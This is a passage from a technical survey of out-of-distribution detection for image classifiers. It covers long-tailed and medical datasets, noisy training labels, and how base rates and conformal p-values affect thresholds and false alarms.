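Feng and colleagues also ran the older methods again. Their results on ImageNet-LT differ sharply from the earlier ones:

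| Method | AUROC | FPR95 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCL | 68.6% | 86.8% | 45.3% |
| EAT | 69.6% | 86.7% | 43.7% |
| COCL | 72.1% | 86.1% | 42.7% |
| Energy loss | 75.6% | 78.2% | 35.7% |
| SOFL | 76.2% | 74.0% | 38.8% |
| RSCL | 78.9% | 73.0% | 46.2% |

Although the energy loss and SOFL were not designed for long-tailed data, they detect unknown pictures better here than PASCL, EAT and COCL. They classify known pictures less accurately. The energy loss scores 11 points higher here than in the table from Liu, Fu and colleagues, and COCL's FPR95 is 10 points worse. Such gaps between research groups' results are larger than most of the gains reported for new methods. RSCL's advantage is therefore clearest when detection and classification are considered together.

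In *Exploiting Inter-Sample Information for Long-tailed Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Udayangani, Dolatabadi and colleagues (2025) use the relationships between pictures. They compute features with a network pretrained on small ImageNet pictures, adjust its normalisation layers to the new data, and link each picture to those with the most similar features. A graph convolutional network repeatedly mixes each picture's features with those of its neighbours. This can help when a truck looks unusual by itself but is similar to other trucks.

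They report a false positive rate 12.6 points below that of the best earlier method on CIFAR10-LT and 8.5 points below on CIFAR100-LT. Accuracy on the tail classes rose by 10.6 and 13.0 points, respectively. Pretraining probably accounts for part of these gains, since ImageNet contains many pictures of ships and trucks, two of the rarest classes in CIFAR10-LT. The method also builds its test graphs from both known and unknown test pictures, so a picture's score can depend on which others are tested with it. A system that receives one picture at a time would have no other test pictures to use.

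### MARVEL on medical images

Medical datasets are often long-tailed, and missing a new disease can harm patients. In *MARVEL*, Anudeep and Sundaresan (2026) trained classifiers on datasets of retinal photographs, skin lesion images and microscope images of colorectal tissue, each with an imbalance ratio of 50.

MARVEL trains three classifiers on shared features. Each classifier's loss adds τ · log(π_c/π_y) to the logit of every wrong class c, where y is the correct class, π_c and π_y are the frequencies of the two classes in the training data, and τ is 0, 1 or 2 depending on the classifier. If c is 50 times as common as y, this adds 3.9 for τ = 1 and 7.8 for τ = 2, so the logit of y must exceed that of c by that much more to get the same loss. The classifier with τ = 0 favours common classes, and the one with τ = 2 favours rare ones. MARVEL averages the class probabilities from all three.

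Each of the three outputs also has an outlier class, and a fourth output separates known pictures from outliers directly. The OOD score is the average of that fourth output and the mean probability of the outlier classes. Without the fourth output, the AUROC on the retinal images fell from 88.7% to 79.6%.

The three classifiers compare the directions of feature vectors, so common classes don't gain an advantage from having long ones. Each class c has a mean direction μ_c and a concentration κ_c, which is high if the feature vectors of its pictures point in nearly the same direction. The logit is log C(κ_c) − log C(‖κ_c μ_c + x‖), where x is the feature vector scaled to length 1 and C is the normalising constant of a bell-shaped distribution on a sphere. This logit approaches the cosine of the angle between x and μ_c for very concentrated classes, and allows curved boundaries for more scattered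 ones.

All the methods trained with everyday photographs from ImageNet as outliers. The unknown pictures included disease or tissue classes held out of training and, at the other extreme, everyday photographs from the collection MS-COCO. The figures are AUROCs:

| Known pictures | Unknown pictures | OE | EAT | COCL | MARVEL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina | held-out classes | 53.6% | 58.7% | 53.2% | 59.9% |
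| Retina | everyday photographs | 92.7% | 67.8% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Skin | held-out classes | 44.8% | 47.8% | 49.2% | 54.0% |
| Skin | everyday photographs | 55.4% | 94.6% | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| Tissue | held-out classes | 61.0% | 62.5% | 52.4% | 69.2% |
| Tissue | everyday photographs | 67.6% | 89.6% | 100.0% | 99.9% |

MARVEL had the highest average AUROC across all kinds of unknown pictures, between 87% and 91% on the three collections. It also classified known pictures best, with a balanced accuracy (the average over classes) of 50.5% on the retina images, compared with 43.9% for COCL. But the unknown pictures in the average AUROC include damaged copies of known pictures and smartphone photographs of similar skin cancers. A detector meant to flag only new classes would have to accept many of these.

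MARVEL is only somewhat better than guessing on the held-out classes, which are the best test of whether a detector can detect a new disease. At a threshold that accepts 95% of the known pictures, it also accepts 91% of the held-out retinal diseases, 95% of the held-out skin lesions and 84% of the held-out tissue types. (The paper lists melanoma as both a known and a held-out skin class, probably a misprint for squamous cell carcinoma, which is missing from both lists.) Training with everyday photographs as outliers evidently does very little to help a network detect diseases missing from its training data.

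## When training labels are wrong

The tests with rare classes used correct training labels. In practice, labels often come from crowd workers, web searches or shop listings, and some are wrong. *A noisy elephant in the room* (Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund, 2024) describes a version of CIFAR-10 for which three crowd workers relabelled each picture. A randomly chosen worker's label was wrong for about 17% of the pictures, and the majority's label was wrong for 9%. Such errors lower a classifier's accuracy and make unknown inputs harder to detect.

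### Kinds of label noise

With symmetric noise, every label has the same chance of changing to any other class. Asymmetric noise affects only particular pairs of classes, usually similar ones. *Open-set Label Noise Can Improve Robustness Against Inherent Label Noise* (Wei, Tao and colleagues, 2021) simulates asymmetric noise on CIFAR-10 by changing 40% of the labels in each of five classes: trucks to automobiles, birds to airplanes, deer to horses, cats to dogs and dogs to cats. Real errors also depend on the picture, since people are more likely to mislabel a blurry photo of a cat than a sharp one.

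With open-set noise, some training pictures belong to none of the known classes, so any label they have is wrong. To simulate this, Wei, Tao and colleagues replace 40% of the CIFAR-10 training pictures with pictures from CIFAR-100. The network then learns to treat these outliers as members of the known classes.

The kind of noise affects how confident a network should be. With ten classes and 40% symmetric noise, 60% of clear truck pictures are labeled "truck" and 4.4% have each of the other nine labels. Cross-entropy is lowest when the network outputs these frequencies, so its confidence would be 60% even on the clearest picture. With the asymmetric noise above, confidence would also be 60% on trucks, but 100% on ships, whose labels are all correct.

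Large networks usually go past this point. Late in training they memorise individual wrong labels and become confident in them, so the result also depends on when training stops.

### Twenty detectors on networks with noisy labels

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues started with correct labels for CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (with both its 100 classes and 20 broader ones), and Clothing1M, a collection of shopping photographs. They added six sets of labels with real errors, and for each of these they made two artificial sets with the same error rate. One artificial set had symmetric errors, and the other confused the same classes as the real labels did, but on randomly chosen pictures.

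The researchers trained three kinds of network, three times each, on each of the 22 sets of labels. They saved every network at its best validation accuracy and again at the end of training, which gave 396 classifiers. They ran 20 post-hoc detectors on each classifier and took the median AUROC over seven sets of unknown pictures, such as digits, food and satellite images.

With only 9% of the CIFAR-10 labels wrong, the median AUROC over all classifiers and detectors fell by more than 5%. The table shows six of the detectors, each with the network that suited it best. "Human" and "symmetric" refer to labels of which about 40% are wrong:

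| Detector | CIFAR-10, correct | CIFAR-10, human | CIFAR-10, symmetric | CIFAR-100, correct | CIFAR-100, human | CIFAR-100, symmetric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAM | 94.5% | 88.6% | 88.0% | 82.9% | 76.3% | 82.6% |
| Mahalanobis distance | 96.1% | 86.7% | 89.2% | 80.1% | 75.0% | 73.5% |
| KNN | 93.6% | 86.3% | 84.1% | 83.3% | 75.7% | 71.4% |
| ODIN | 91.5% | 84.1% | 80.1% | 83.6% | 74.9% | 67.2% |
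| Energy score | 91.3% | 83.0% | 77.4% | 81.4% | 73.7% | 67.4% |
| MSP | 91.3% | 82.5% | 80.1% | 79.9% | 70.9% | 66.9% |

Detectors that compare an input's features with those of the training images did best, probably because they depend less on which class the network predicts. But GRAM and a multi-layer version of the Mahalanobis distance worked well only on ResNet-18, and were often worse than guessing on the other two kinds of network.

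Most detectors did worse with symmetric noise than with real labelling errors at the same rate, although classification accuracy was about the same. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues suggest that symmetric noise lowers the network's confidence on all known pictures, whereas errors concentrated on certain classes or pictures let it stay confident about the rest.

ODIN's pixel shift did not help, and tuning chose a step size of 0 more often as the error rate rose. With symmetric noise on CIFAR-10, ODIN and the MSP had exactly the same AUROC, probably because tuning had turned off both the shift and the temperature scaling.

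Stopping training early helped almost every detector. The Mahalanobis distance needs class means, and computing them from the large training set with its wrong labels gave better results than using a small validation set with correct ones. For CIFAR-100, the validation set had only 1,000 pictures, about ten per class.

### Detectors that confuse mistakes with unknown inputs

Humblot-Renaux and colleagues also measured how well each detector separated unknown pictures from known pictures that the network had misclassified. For the MSP, the median AUROC was about 50%, no better than guessing, and it hardly depended on the network's accuracy. Only four detectors reached 60%, and none of the others exceeded 55%. The MSP did somewhat better in Krumpl and colleagues' test of ImageNet networks with correct labels, with an average AUROC of 67.7%.

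This confusion helps explain why detection gets worse as accuracy falls. If a network classifies a share a of the known pictures correctly, the ordinary AUROC is a weighted average:

AUROC = a · AUROC(correct against unknown) + (1 − a) · AUROC(misclassified against unknown)

Suppose the two AUROCs on the right are 90% and 50%. The overall AUROC is then 88% when accuracy is 95%, but only 78% when accuracy is 70%. The ten-point drop comes entirely from the lower accuracy, since the detector separates each group from unknown pictures as well as before. On a dataset where the classifier makes few mistakes, the overall AUROC barely reflects how poorly the detector separates misclassified pictures from unknown ones.

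Label noise also made detection worse in a pretrained network. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues took a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, trained it with symmetric label noise on half the classes of a bird or aircraft dataset, and used the other half as unknown classes. The AUROC moved closer to 50% when there was more label noise and when the unknown classes were more similar to the known ones.

### Accurate networks with poor detection

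All these classifiers used ordinary training. Noisy-label learners are training methods designed to stay accurate despite wrong labels. DivideMix, for example, trusts the labels of training pictures with a small loss and treats the other pictures as unlabelled. Mao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *When Accuracy Is Not Enough*, trained networks with seven such methods and scored inputs by their energy. They used no unknown pictures for training or tuning. The table shows the results for CIFAR-100 with 50% symmetric noise:

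| Method | Accuracy | Near-OOD AUROC | Far-OOD AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProMix | 79.3% | 76.1% | 63.9% |
| UNICON | 77.6% | 75.7% | 76.1% |
| PSSCL | 77.0% | 77.4% | 73.2% |
| DivideMix | 75.6% | 76.8% | 60.4% |
| LongReMix | 75.5% | 76.2% | 72.5% |
| RRL | 74.6% | 47.8% | 56.6% |
| L2B | 58.4% | 68.4% | 60.3% |

The far-OOD results are better evidence than the near-OOD results that accuracy is a poor guide to detection. ProMix is the most accurate method, but its far-OOD AUROC is 12 points below UNICON's. DivideMix and LongReMix have almost the same accuracy, but their far-OOD AUROCs also differ by 12 points. Near-OOD AUROCs range from 47.8% to 77.4% among six methods with similar accuracy, but only because of RRL. The other five are within two points of each other.

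On datasets with real label errors, higher accuracy did not always come with better OOD detection. On Food-101N, a collection of food photographs from the web, RRL had both the highest accuracy (85.0%) and the highest far-OOD AUROC (97.7%). On Animal-10N, ProMix was the most accurate method (84.1%), but UNICON had the highest AUROC (87.2%) with an accuracy of only 71.7%. On CIFAR-10 with human labels, 40% of them wrong, RRL was 85.7% accurate but had an AUROC of 42.9%, which is worse than guessing.

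Most of these figures come from a single training run, so small differences may be due to chance. Some figures may also be copying errors, because five of the six methods tested on human labels for CIFAR-10 have the same AUROC, to one decimal place, for two different sets of labels, although their accuracies differ.

### Uncertainty collapse

Mao and colleagues attribute the poor detection to what they call uncertainty collapse. The network assigns high uncertainty to many of the known pictures it misclassifies, and their scores fall in the same range as those of unknown inputs. A threshold that rejects the unknown inputs therefore also rejects these pictures.

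To locate the overlap, they divided known test pictures by whether the network classified them correctly and whether its confidence was above the median. Low-confidence mistakes made up 93.2% of all mistakes in their pooled data. Across seven noise settings, the AUROC for separating mistakes from far-OOD inputs was between 0.2 and 0.5 for low-confidence mistakes and between 0.5 and 0.9 for high-confidence ones.

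The 93.2% figure overstates the share of these mistakes in the harder settings. In the breakdown by setting, their share exceeds 93% only for CIFAR-10 with 20% symmetric noise, and it is 64% for CIFAR-100 with 50% noise. The network that produced the 64% figure classified only about 32% of the pictures correctly, far less than any of the seven methods in the table, so the breakdown is weak evidence about accurate networks.

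It is also unsurprising that a score closely related to confidence is similar for low-confidence mistakes and unknown inputs. A comparison between correct and noisy labels is more informative. With DivideMix, the AUROC for separating mistakes from unknown inputs fell from about 71% with correct labels to about 50% with noisy ones, even though the network made fewer mistakes. The noise therefore lowered the AUROC by changing the scores that mistakes received, not by increasing their number.

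The features show a similar overlap. On CIFAR-100 with 50% label noise, the features of correctly classified pictures varied along roughly 50 to 69 directions, those of unknown pictures along 35 to 42, and those of misclassified pictures along 23 to 30. Mao and colleagues think that conflicting labels make the network ignore class-specific details, which leaves misclassified pictures near the boundaries between classes, where unknown pictures also tend to lie.

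### A partial repair with virtual outliers

Mao and colleagues tried to widen the gap with Virtual Margin Regularization (VMR). VMR adds VOS's virtual outliers and energy loss to the training, using only known pictures that the noisy-label learner treats as correctly labelled. The rest of the training and the score at test time stay the same.

Adding VMR to PSSCL on CIFAR-10 raised the far-OOD AUROC from 92.3% to 95.9% with 50% symmetric noise and from 87.5% to 93.7% with 40% asymmetric noise. With 40% human errors, the AUROC rose by 9.7 points. Accuracy improved slightly in all three settings.

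These gains show that VMR helps one learner detect inputs that differ clearly from its training data. Near-OOD detection improved less consistently, and the published gains do not include CIFAR-100. Mao and colleagues also do not report how well the repaired networks separate mistakes from unknown inputs, so the higher AUROC does not show that VMR removed the overlap it was designed to remove.

### NOODLE

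Al Azad and Ibrahim (2025), in *Tackling the Noisy Elephant in the Room*, combine a correction for wrong labels with a change to the features. Their method, NOODLE, uses a transition matrix T, whose entry T_ij is the probability that a picture of class i receives label j. If p is the network's prediction of the true class, its prediction of the observed label is

q_j = sum over i of p_i · T_ij

The loss is −log q for the observed label. Suppose annotators label 30% of cats as dogs and 10% of dogs as cats:

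| True class | Label "cat" | Label "dog" |
|---|---|---|
| Cat | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Dog | 0.1 | 0.9 |

For a clear picture of a cat, the network can output p = (1, 0). The matrix turns this into q = (0.7, 0.3), which matches how often each label occurs, so the average loss is 0.61, the lowest possible. With ordinary cross-entropy, the network would have to output (0.7, 0.3) to reach that loss. The correction therefore lets the network output full confidence in the cat despite the wrong labels.

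NOODLE learns T together with the network, starting from a matrix that represents no label errors. Minimizing the loss does not guarantee the correct T, so training also needs something else that favors the correct solution. For example, if T stays at its starting value and the network outputs (0.7, 0.3) for cats and (0.1, 0.9) for dogs, the loss is just as low as with the correct T.

The other part of NOODLE acts on the features. If a network groups pictures by class, a few directions describe most of the variation in their features. For each batch, NOODLE finds about as many main directions as there are classes. It splits each feature vector h into a part h_ID within those directions and a remainder r, and adds this penalty to the loss:

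λ · (‖r₁‖ + … + ‖r_N‖)

The penalty uses the lengths of the remainders without squaring them, so it pushes most remainders towards zero but allows a few large ones. Lengths of 2 and 0 give the same penalty as lengths of 1 and 1, whereas if the lengths were squared, the uneven pair would give twice the penalty of the even pair. The large remainders can account for pictures that do not fit the class structure.

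After training, NOODLE stores the h_ID part for every training picture. A new picture's score is the distance from its full feature vector to the k-th nearest stored part. Another version uses the Mahalanobis distance instead.

Al Azad and Ibrahim trained a DenseNet on CIFAR-10 with symmetric noise. The table gives the average FPR95 over six far-OOD sets. The methods with a transition matrix, CM and VolMinNet, use the nearest-neighbour distance as their score but have no penalty on the features:

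| Method | 10% noise | 30% noise | 50% noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSP | 60.4% | 62.6% | 76.1% |
| Nearest-neighbour distance | 33.8% | 36.4% | 49.7% |
| CM | 18.5% | 23.9% | 31.4% |
| VolMinNet | 16.6% | 27.8% | 34.0% |
| NOODLE | 13.3% | 19.6% | 27.3% |

Correcting the loss accounts for most of the gain, and the penalty on the features lowers the error by another three to five points. NOODLE also helps when the labels are correct, with an FPR95 of 14.4%, compared with 21.1% for the nearest-neighbour distance.

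On human labels, NOODLE's FPR95 was 25.3% for Animal-10N and 36.5% for CIFAR-100, compared with 29.3% and 43.2% for the best other methods. The result for CIFAR-10 with 40% human errors is less certain. In the main comparison, NOODLE's FPR95 is 27.9%, and symmetric cross-entropy, a loss designed to tolerate wrong labels, has 34.5%. But the detailed results for that loss average 25.6%, which would put it ahead of NOODLE.

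The same experiment again shows that a method can classify accurately but detect unknown classes poorly. Co-teaching, in which two networks choose training pictures for each other, had the highest accuracy, 86.3%, but an FPR95 of 82.1%. Al Azad and Ibrahim chose the best version of NOODLE for each main comparison, which gives it some advantage. They also did not test unknown classes similar to the known ones.

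### Random labels on outliers

Deliberately wrong labels can also help if they are given to pictures that belong to no known class. Wei, Tao and colleagues add such pictures, called auxiliary outliers, to training. At every step, they give each one a new label drawn at random from the K known classes, and they train on these labels with ordinary cross-entropy.

On average, this is the same as OE. If the random label is j, the loss is −log p_j. Every class has a probability of 1/K of being drawn, so the expected loss is

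−(1/K) · (log p₁ + … + log p_K) = L_OE

The gradients agree as well. For label j, the gradient on logit k is p_k − 1 if k = j and p_k otherwise. Subtracting 1 happens with probability 1/K, so the average is p_k − 1/K, as under OE. For an outlier with the probabilities (0.90, 0.07, 0.03), the three possible gradients are:

| Random label | Logit 1 | Logit 2 | Logit 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Class 1 | −0.10 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
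| Class 2 | 0.90 | −0.93 | 0.03 |
| Class 3 | 0.90 | 0.07 | −0.97 |
| Average | 0.57 | −0.26 | −0.30 |

The label has to be new each time. With a fixed label, the network could memorise it and become fully confident about the outlier.

Individual training steps still differ from those of OE. Once the network gives an outlier equal probabilities for all classes, OE's gradient is zero, but a random label still pushes one logit up and the others down. Wei, Tao and colleagues argue that the network never finishes fitting these random labels, and that this uses up capacity it would otherwise use to memorise the wrong labels of known pictures. In a related experiment with fixed random labels, adding more outliers slowed that memorisation. Adding pictures of the known classes with random labels lowered accuracy, however, because they contradict what the network should learn.

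They trained a Wide ResNet on CIFAR-10 with 40% symmetric noise and scored inputs by the MSP. The averages cover ten unknown sets, including three of artificial noise:

| Training | Accuracy | Average FPR95 | FPR95, CIFAR-100 | Average FPR95, correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 77.9% | 92.0% | 94.9% | 30.2% |
| OE | 78.1% | 24.9% | 71.1% | 4.8% |
| Random labels on outliers | 86.3% | 13.4% | 50.2% | 5.2% |

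When the training labels are correct, OE and random labels detect unknown pictures about equally well, as the derivation suggests. When training labels are wrong, random labels detect unknown pictures better than OE and also raise accuracy by eight points, which OE does not. Part of the gain in detection probably comes from the higher accuracy, since the network makes fewer mistakes that a detector can confuse with unknown pictures.

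Random labels also raised accuracy with the other kinds of noise, from 78.3% to 90.0% with asymmetric noise and from 88.5% to 91.5% with open-set noise. Wei, Tao and colleagues caution that they studied only outliers whose labels are unrelated to their content. Lynxes that are always labeled "cat" are a different case, because the network can learn that lynxes are cats.

### Wrong labels in rare classes

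Wrong labels do the most damage in rare classes. Of the roughly 12,400 training pictures in CIFAR10-LT, only 50 show trucks. With 40% symmetric noise, about 30 trucks keep their label, while about 549 other pictures are labelled "truck". As a result, only 5% of the pictures labelled "truck" are trucks, whereas 90% of those labelled "airplane" are airplanes. The noise also makes the class sizes look much more even, because the largest class has less than six times as many labels as the smallest, although the true ratio is 100.

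*Label-Noise Learning with Intrinsically Long-Tailed Data* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how, when some labels are wrong, the observed labels no longer show which classes are rare, and the few correctly labelled pictures in those classes are hard to tell from the mislabelled ones.

The usual rule of trusting pictures with a small loss makes this worse. As *Robust Long-Tailed Learning under Label Noise* (2021) explains, networks learn common classes first and tend to classify rare ones as common ones, so a correctly labelled truck can have a large loss. In *Learning from Long-Tailed Noisy Data with Sample Selection and Balanced Loss* (2022), after ten passes through long-tailed CIFAR-10, mislabelled pictures in the largest class tended to have smaller losses than correctly labelled pictures in the smallest class. A single cut-off would keep the mislabelled pictures and discard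 the rare ones. The paper proposes comparing losses only among pictures with the same label.

Even then, a real truck and a cat labelled "truck" can have the same loss if the network gives "truck" a probability of 10% for both. Lu, Zhang and colleagues therefore also look at the other probabilities. Their method, TABASCO, measures how much the prediction disagrees with the label and multiplies the result by

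largest class probability / probability of the observed label

with an upper limit. If the network gives "cat" 80% for the mislabelled cat, the factor is 8. If its highest probability for the real truck is 30%, the factor is 3. The cat therefore looks more suspicious.

This works poorly when all the wrongly labelled pictures in a class come from one other class, because the predictions for correctly and wrongly labelled pictures then look alike. For such cases, TABASCO compares each picture's features with the average features of representative pictures with the same label. For each class, it uses either predictions or features, whichever better separates correct labels from wrong ones. It then keeps the labels that seem correct and treats the remaining pictures as unlabelled.

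Removing as many errors as possible isn't always the best goal. Li, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, fine-tuned the vision-language model CLIP on a long-tailed version of CIFAR-100 with an imbalance ratio of 10. They compared several ways of correcting the labels:

| Training labels | Share of wrong labels | Accuracy | Accuracy on rare classes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected | 50% | 79.5% | 78.8% |
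| Same correction for all classes, version 1 | 24% | 79.6% | 78.2% |
| Same correction for all classes, version 2 | 25% | 76.8% | 77.0% |
| CARE | 28% | 80.9% | 80.2% |
| True labels | 0% | 84.8% | 82.9% |

When the correction treated all classes alike, halving the number of wrong labels barely improved accuracy or even lowered it. CARE leaves more wrong labels overall but corrects rare classes more carefully. It combines the observed label with two predictions from CLIP, one based on the class names and one from the fine-tuned image network, and requires closer agreement for rare classes.

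According to *Learning from Imperfect Text Guidance* (2026), methods that handle both problems fall short when many labels are wrong, because the wrong labels also distort the features these methods rely on.

Open-set noise consists of training pictures that belong to none of the known classes, so relabelling can't correct them. *Combating Noisy Labels through Fostering Self- and Neighbor-Consistency* (2026) proposes finding them by comparing two predictions for the same picture. The predictions usually agree if the picture is mislabelled but belongs to a known class, such as dogs, and tend to disagree if it belongs to none. This difference fades late in training, as predictions converge. Predictions may also disagree for pictures from rare classes, so the test could mistake these for pictures from outside the known classes.

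TABASCO and CARE aim at classification, and their experiments do not measure OOD detection. Random labels on outliers are a more direct candidate for handling wrong labels, rare classes and detection together. *Open-Sampling* draws the label of class j with probability

(α − β_j) / (Kα − 1)

where β_j is the share of training pictures in class j. A small α favours rare classes, and a large α makes all classes almost equally likely, as in Wei, Tao and colleagues' method. On CIFAR10-LT with correct labels, α = 5 draws every class between 9% and 11% of the time. Compared with the default, it raised the AUROC from 92.4% to 94.3% but lowered accuracy from 77.6% to 75.2%, and the FPR95 changed little.

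Wrong labels would give Open-Sampling the wrong class shares. In the truck example, trucks would seem to make up 4.7% of the data instead of 0.4%. With α = 5, this error would hardly change the random labels, so nearly uniform labels may be safer. However, neither study tested wrong labels and rare classes together.

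## What a flag is worth when unknown inputs are rare

Benchmarks usually test a detector on thousands of unknown inputs. After deployment, unknown inputs may be a small share of all inputs, and most flags can then be false alarms, even if the detector did well on the benchmark.

In statistics, "rare event" often means a known class with very few examples. *Variational Inference of Extremes for Rare Event Modeling* (Qian, Tao and colleagues, 2026) uses the term this way for events such as traffic crashes. A classifier can learn such a class from its labelled examples, but it has no examples of an unknown input. *DNN-GDITD* (Chudasama, Surisetty and colleagues, 2024) mentions a self-driving car that classified the moon as a yellow traffic light. The moon was an unknown input, while yellow lights are a rare known class because traffic lights are usually red or green.

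### How often a flag is right

Suppose 10,000 inputs arrive and 1% of them are unknown. A detector with an FPR95 of 30% catches 70 of the 100 unknown inputs and wrongly flags 495 of the 9,900 known ones. Only about one in eight of its 565 flags is correct.

In general, let π be the base rate, which is the share of inputs that are unknown. Let r be the share of unknown inputs that the detector flags and a the share of known inputs that it flags. Then

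share of flags that are right = π·r / (π·r + (1 − π)·a)

A stricter threshold lowers both a and r. To see the effect, assume that the scores of known and unknown inputs follow two bell curves of equal width, far enough apart to give an FPR95 of 30%. The last three columns show the share of flags that are right at three base rates:

| Known inputs flagged | Unknown inputs flagged | 10% unknown | 1% unknown | 0.1% unknown |
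|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 70% | 61% | 12% | 1.4% |
| 1% | 44% | 83% | 31% | 4.2% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 95% | 64% | 15% |

The AUROC is about 94% in all nine cases, so it cannot show whether most flags will be right.

Flags can be useful even if most are wrong. At a base rate of 1% and the loosest threshold, someone has to check about eight flagged inputs to find one unknown input. That is worthwhile if missing an unknown input is worse than doing eight checks. The strictest threshold reduces the false alarms from 495 to about 10, but it misses 82 unknown inputs instead of 30.

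When unknown inputs are very rare, the false alarm rate matters much more than the share of unknown inputs caught. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, considers a computer network that logs a million records a day, about 20 of them from intrusions. If a detector catches all 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 100,000, 66% of its alarms are right. If it catches only 70% of the intrusive records, 58% of its alarms are still right. But if it catches all 20 and wrongly flags one ordinary record in 1,000, only about 2% of its alarms are right. Axelsson concludes from studies of operators in power stations and factories that most people stop trusting an alarm once half of its warnings are false.

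Recent detectors have the same problem. *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (2026) describes a detector of attacks on AI agents that has an AUROC of 87.9% but raises about 12 false alerts for every true one when 2% of cases are attacks.

### Setting a threshold from known inputs

One can set a threshold without any unknown inputs by scoring a calibration set of known inputs and choosing a threshold that flags a tolerable share of them. With 1,000 calibration inputs and a tolerance of 1%, the detector flags any input that scores at or below the tenth-lowest calibration score. The calibration set must not overlap with the training set, because networks tend to be more confident on inputs they were trained on.

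A team can set the tolerated false alarm rate according to how many false alarms its staff can handle. A team that can handle 50 per 10,000 inputs would choose 0.5%. This limits false alarms but does not determine how many unknown inputs the detector will catch. The share of flags that are correct also depends on how common unknown inputs are, which cannot be estimated from the calibration set.

The choice of threshold can also change which detector is best. In *Out-Of-Distribution Is Not Magic*, Meiri, Dubin and colleagues (2025) compared detectors of unknown kinds of internet traffic and found that the best method changed with the rejection rate. Raising that rate from 10% to 30% improved the true detection rate by up to 60%, while the false detection rate rose by less than 10%. Such high rejection rates only make sense where unknown traffic is common. If 1% of the traffic is unknown and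 a detector rejects 30% of it all, at most about one rejection in 30 is right.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for systems that learn by trial and error, likewise advises against choosing a detector by AUROC alone. Some detectors ranked normal and abnormal situations well, but their scores did not cross the alarm threshold in time.

### Conformal p-values

Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, study a way of setting thresholds that comes with a guarantee. If higher scores mean more familiar inputs, the p-value of a new input x is

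p(x) = (1 + number of calibration inputs that score no higher than x) / (n + 1)

where n is the size of the calibration set. With 999 calibration inputs, four of which score no higher than x, the p-value is 5/1,000 = 0.5%.

If x is a known input from the same distribution as the calibration set, it is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all n + 1 inputs. The chance that its p-value is at most α is therefore at most α. Flagging inputs with p ≤ α thus keeps the false alarm rate at or below α on average, for any network and any score.

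The chance that an input is known depends on the base rate, so a p-value of 1% does not mean that the input has a 1% chance of being known. In the example above, flagging every input with p ≤ 5% produces about 495 false alarms.

The guarantee is also an average over possible calibration sets, but a user normally has only one. The actual false alarm rate varies from set to set, following a beta distribution. With 999 calibration inputs and a target of 1%, its standard deviation is 0.3 percentage points, and about 7% of calibration sets lead to a rate above 1.5%. In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Should Use Conformal Prediction (and Vice-versa?)*, Novello, Dalmau and Andeol (2024) tested this with 53 calibration sets of 10,000 house numbers each and found that the actual rates varied as predicted.

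Bates and colleagues correct for this by raising p-values so that they are valid for at least a chosen share of calibration sets, such as 90%. With 1,000 calibration inputs, one such correction raises a p-value from 2.5% to 3.8%, so the detector catches fewer unknown inputs. Novello and colleagues applied the same idea to OpenOOD's AUROCs. Requiring 99% certainty that the false alarm rates were not underestimated lowered the AUROCs by about one to two points. Many new methods report gains of that size, although the correction lowered most detectors' results by similar amounts.

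### Limiting the share of false flags

A user may care more about the share of flags that are wrong than about the false alarm rate. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure controls this share for a batch of m new inputs, and the user does not need to know the base rate. It sorts the inputs' p-values from lowest to highest, finds the largest r for which the r-th p-value is at most r·q/m, where q is the tolerated share of wrong flags, and flags the r inputs with the lowest p-values. Bates and colleagues prove that the share of wrong flags is at most q on average, even though all the p-values depend on the same calibration set.

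However, the procedure may flag nothing when unknown inputs are rare, because no p-value can be lower than 1/(n + 1). With 999 calibration inputs, that minimum is 0.1%. With 10,000 new inputs and q = 20%, the limit r·q/m only reaches 0.1% at r = 50, so the procedure flags either at least 50 inputs or none. With 9,999 calibration inputs, it can flag as few as five.

The guarantee also doesn't cover how many unknown inputs the procedure catches. Bates and colleagues tested a variant on seven collections, with 10% unknown inputs and q = 20%. The average share of wrong flags ranged from 2.5% to 20.2%. The variant caught 98% of unknown inputs on one collection and 68% on credit card fraud, but at most about 1% on two others.

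### Rare classes and errors in the calibration set

The guarantee covers known inputs as a whole, not each class. Suppose a rare class makes up 5% of the calibration set, and the threshold flags 43% of its members but only 3% of the other inputs. The overall false alarm rate is 5%, as intended. If the rare class makes up half of the known inputs in use, the rate rises to 23%. Bashari, Sesia and Romano (2025), in *Robust Conformal Outlier Detection under Contaminated Reference Data*, mention earlier methods that reweight the calibration data when class frequencies change.

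One could instead compute a separate p-value for each class, using only that class's calibration inputs, and flag an input only if all its p-values are at most α. This limits the false alarm rate for every class, but the detector never flags anything if even one class has too few calibration inputs. For α = 1%, each class needs at least 99, because with fewer its p-value is always above 1%. CIFAR10-LT, for example, has only 50 trucks in its whole training set.

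If some calibration pictures of cats are mislabeled "dog", the ordinary p-value does not change, because it uses only the scores, but separate p-values for each class do. With wrong labels in the training data, the detector may catch fewer unknown inputs, but the limit on false alarms still holds.

Unknown inputs in the calibration set are a different problem. They usually have low scores, so they push the threshold down. Suppose 30 of 1,000 calibration inputs are unknown and the target is 2%, which places the threshold at the twentieth-lowest score. If 18 of the 20 lowest scores belong to unknown inputs, the threshold flags only two of the 970 known ones, or 0.2%. Bashari and colleagues prove the general bound

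false alarm rate ≤ α − n₁/(n₀ + 1) · (1 − α − F)

where n₀ and n₁ are the numbers of known and unknown calibration inputs, and F is the average share of the unknown ones that the threshold accepts. The false alarm rate therefore stays below the target as long as F is less than 1 − α. If the unknown calibration inputs look more familiar than the known ones, the rate can exceed the target.

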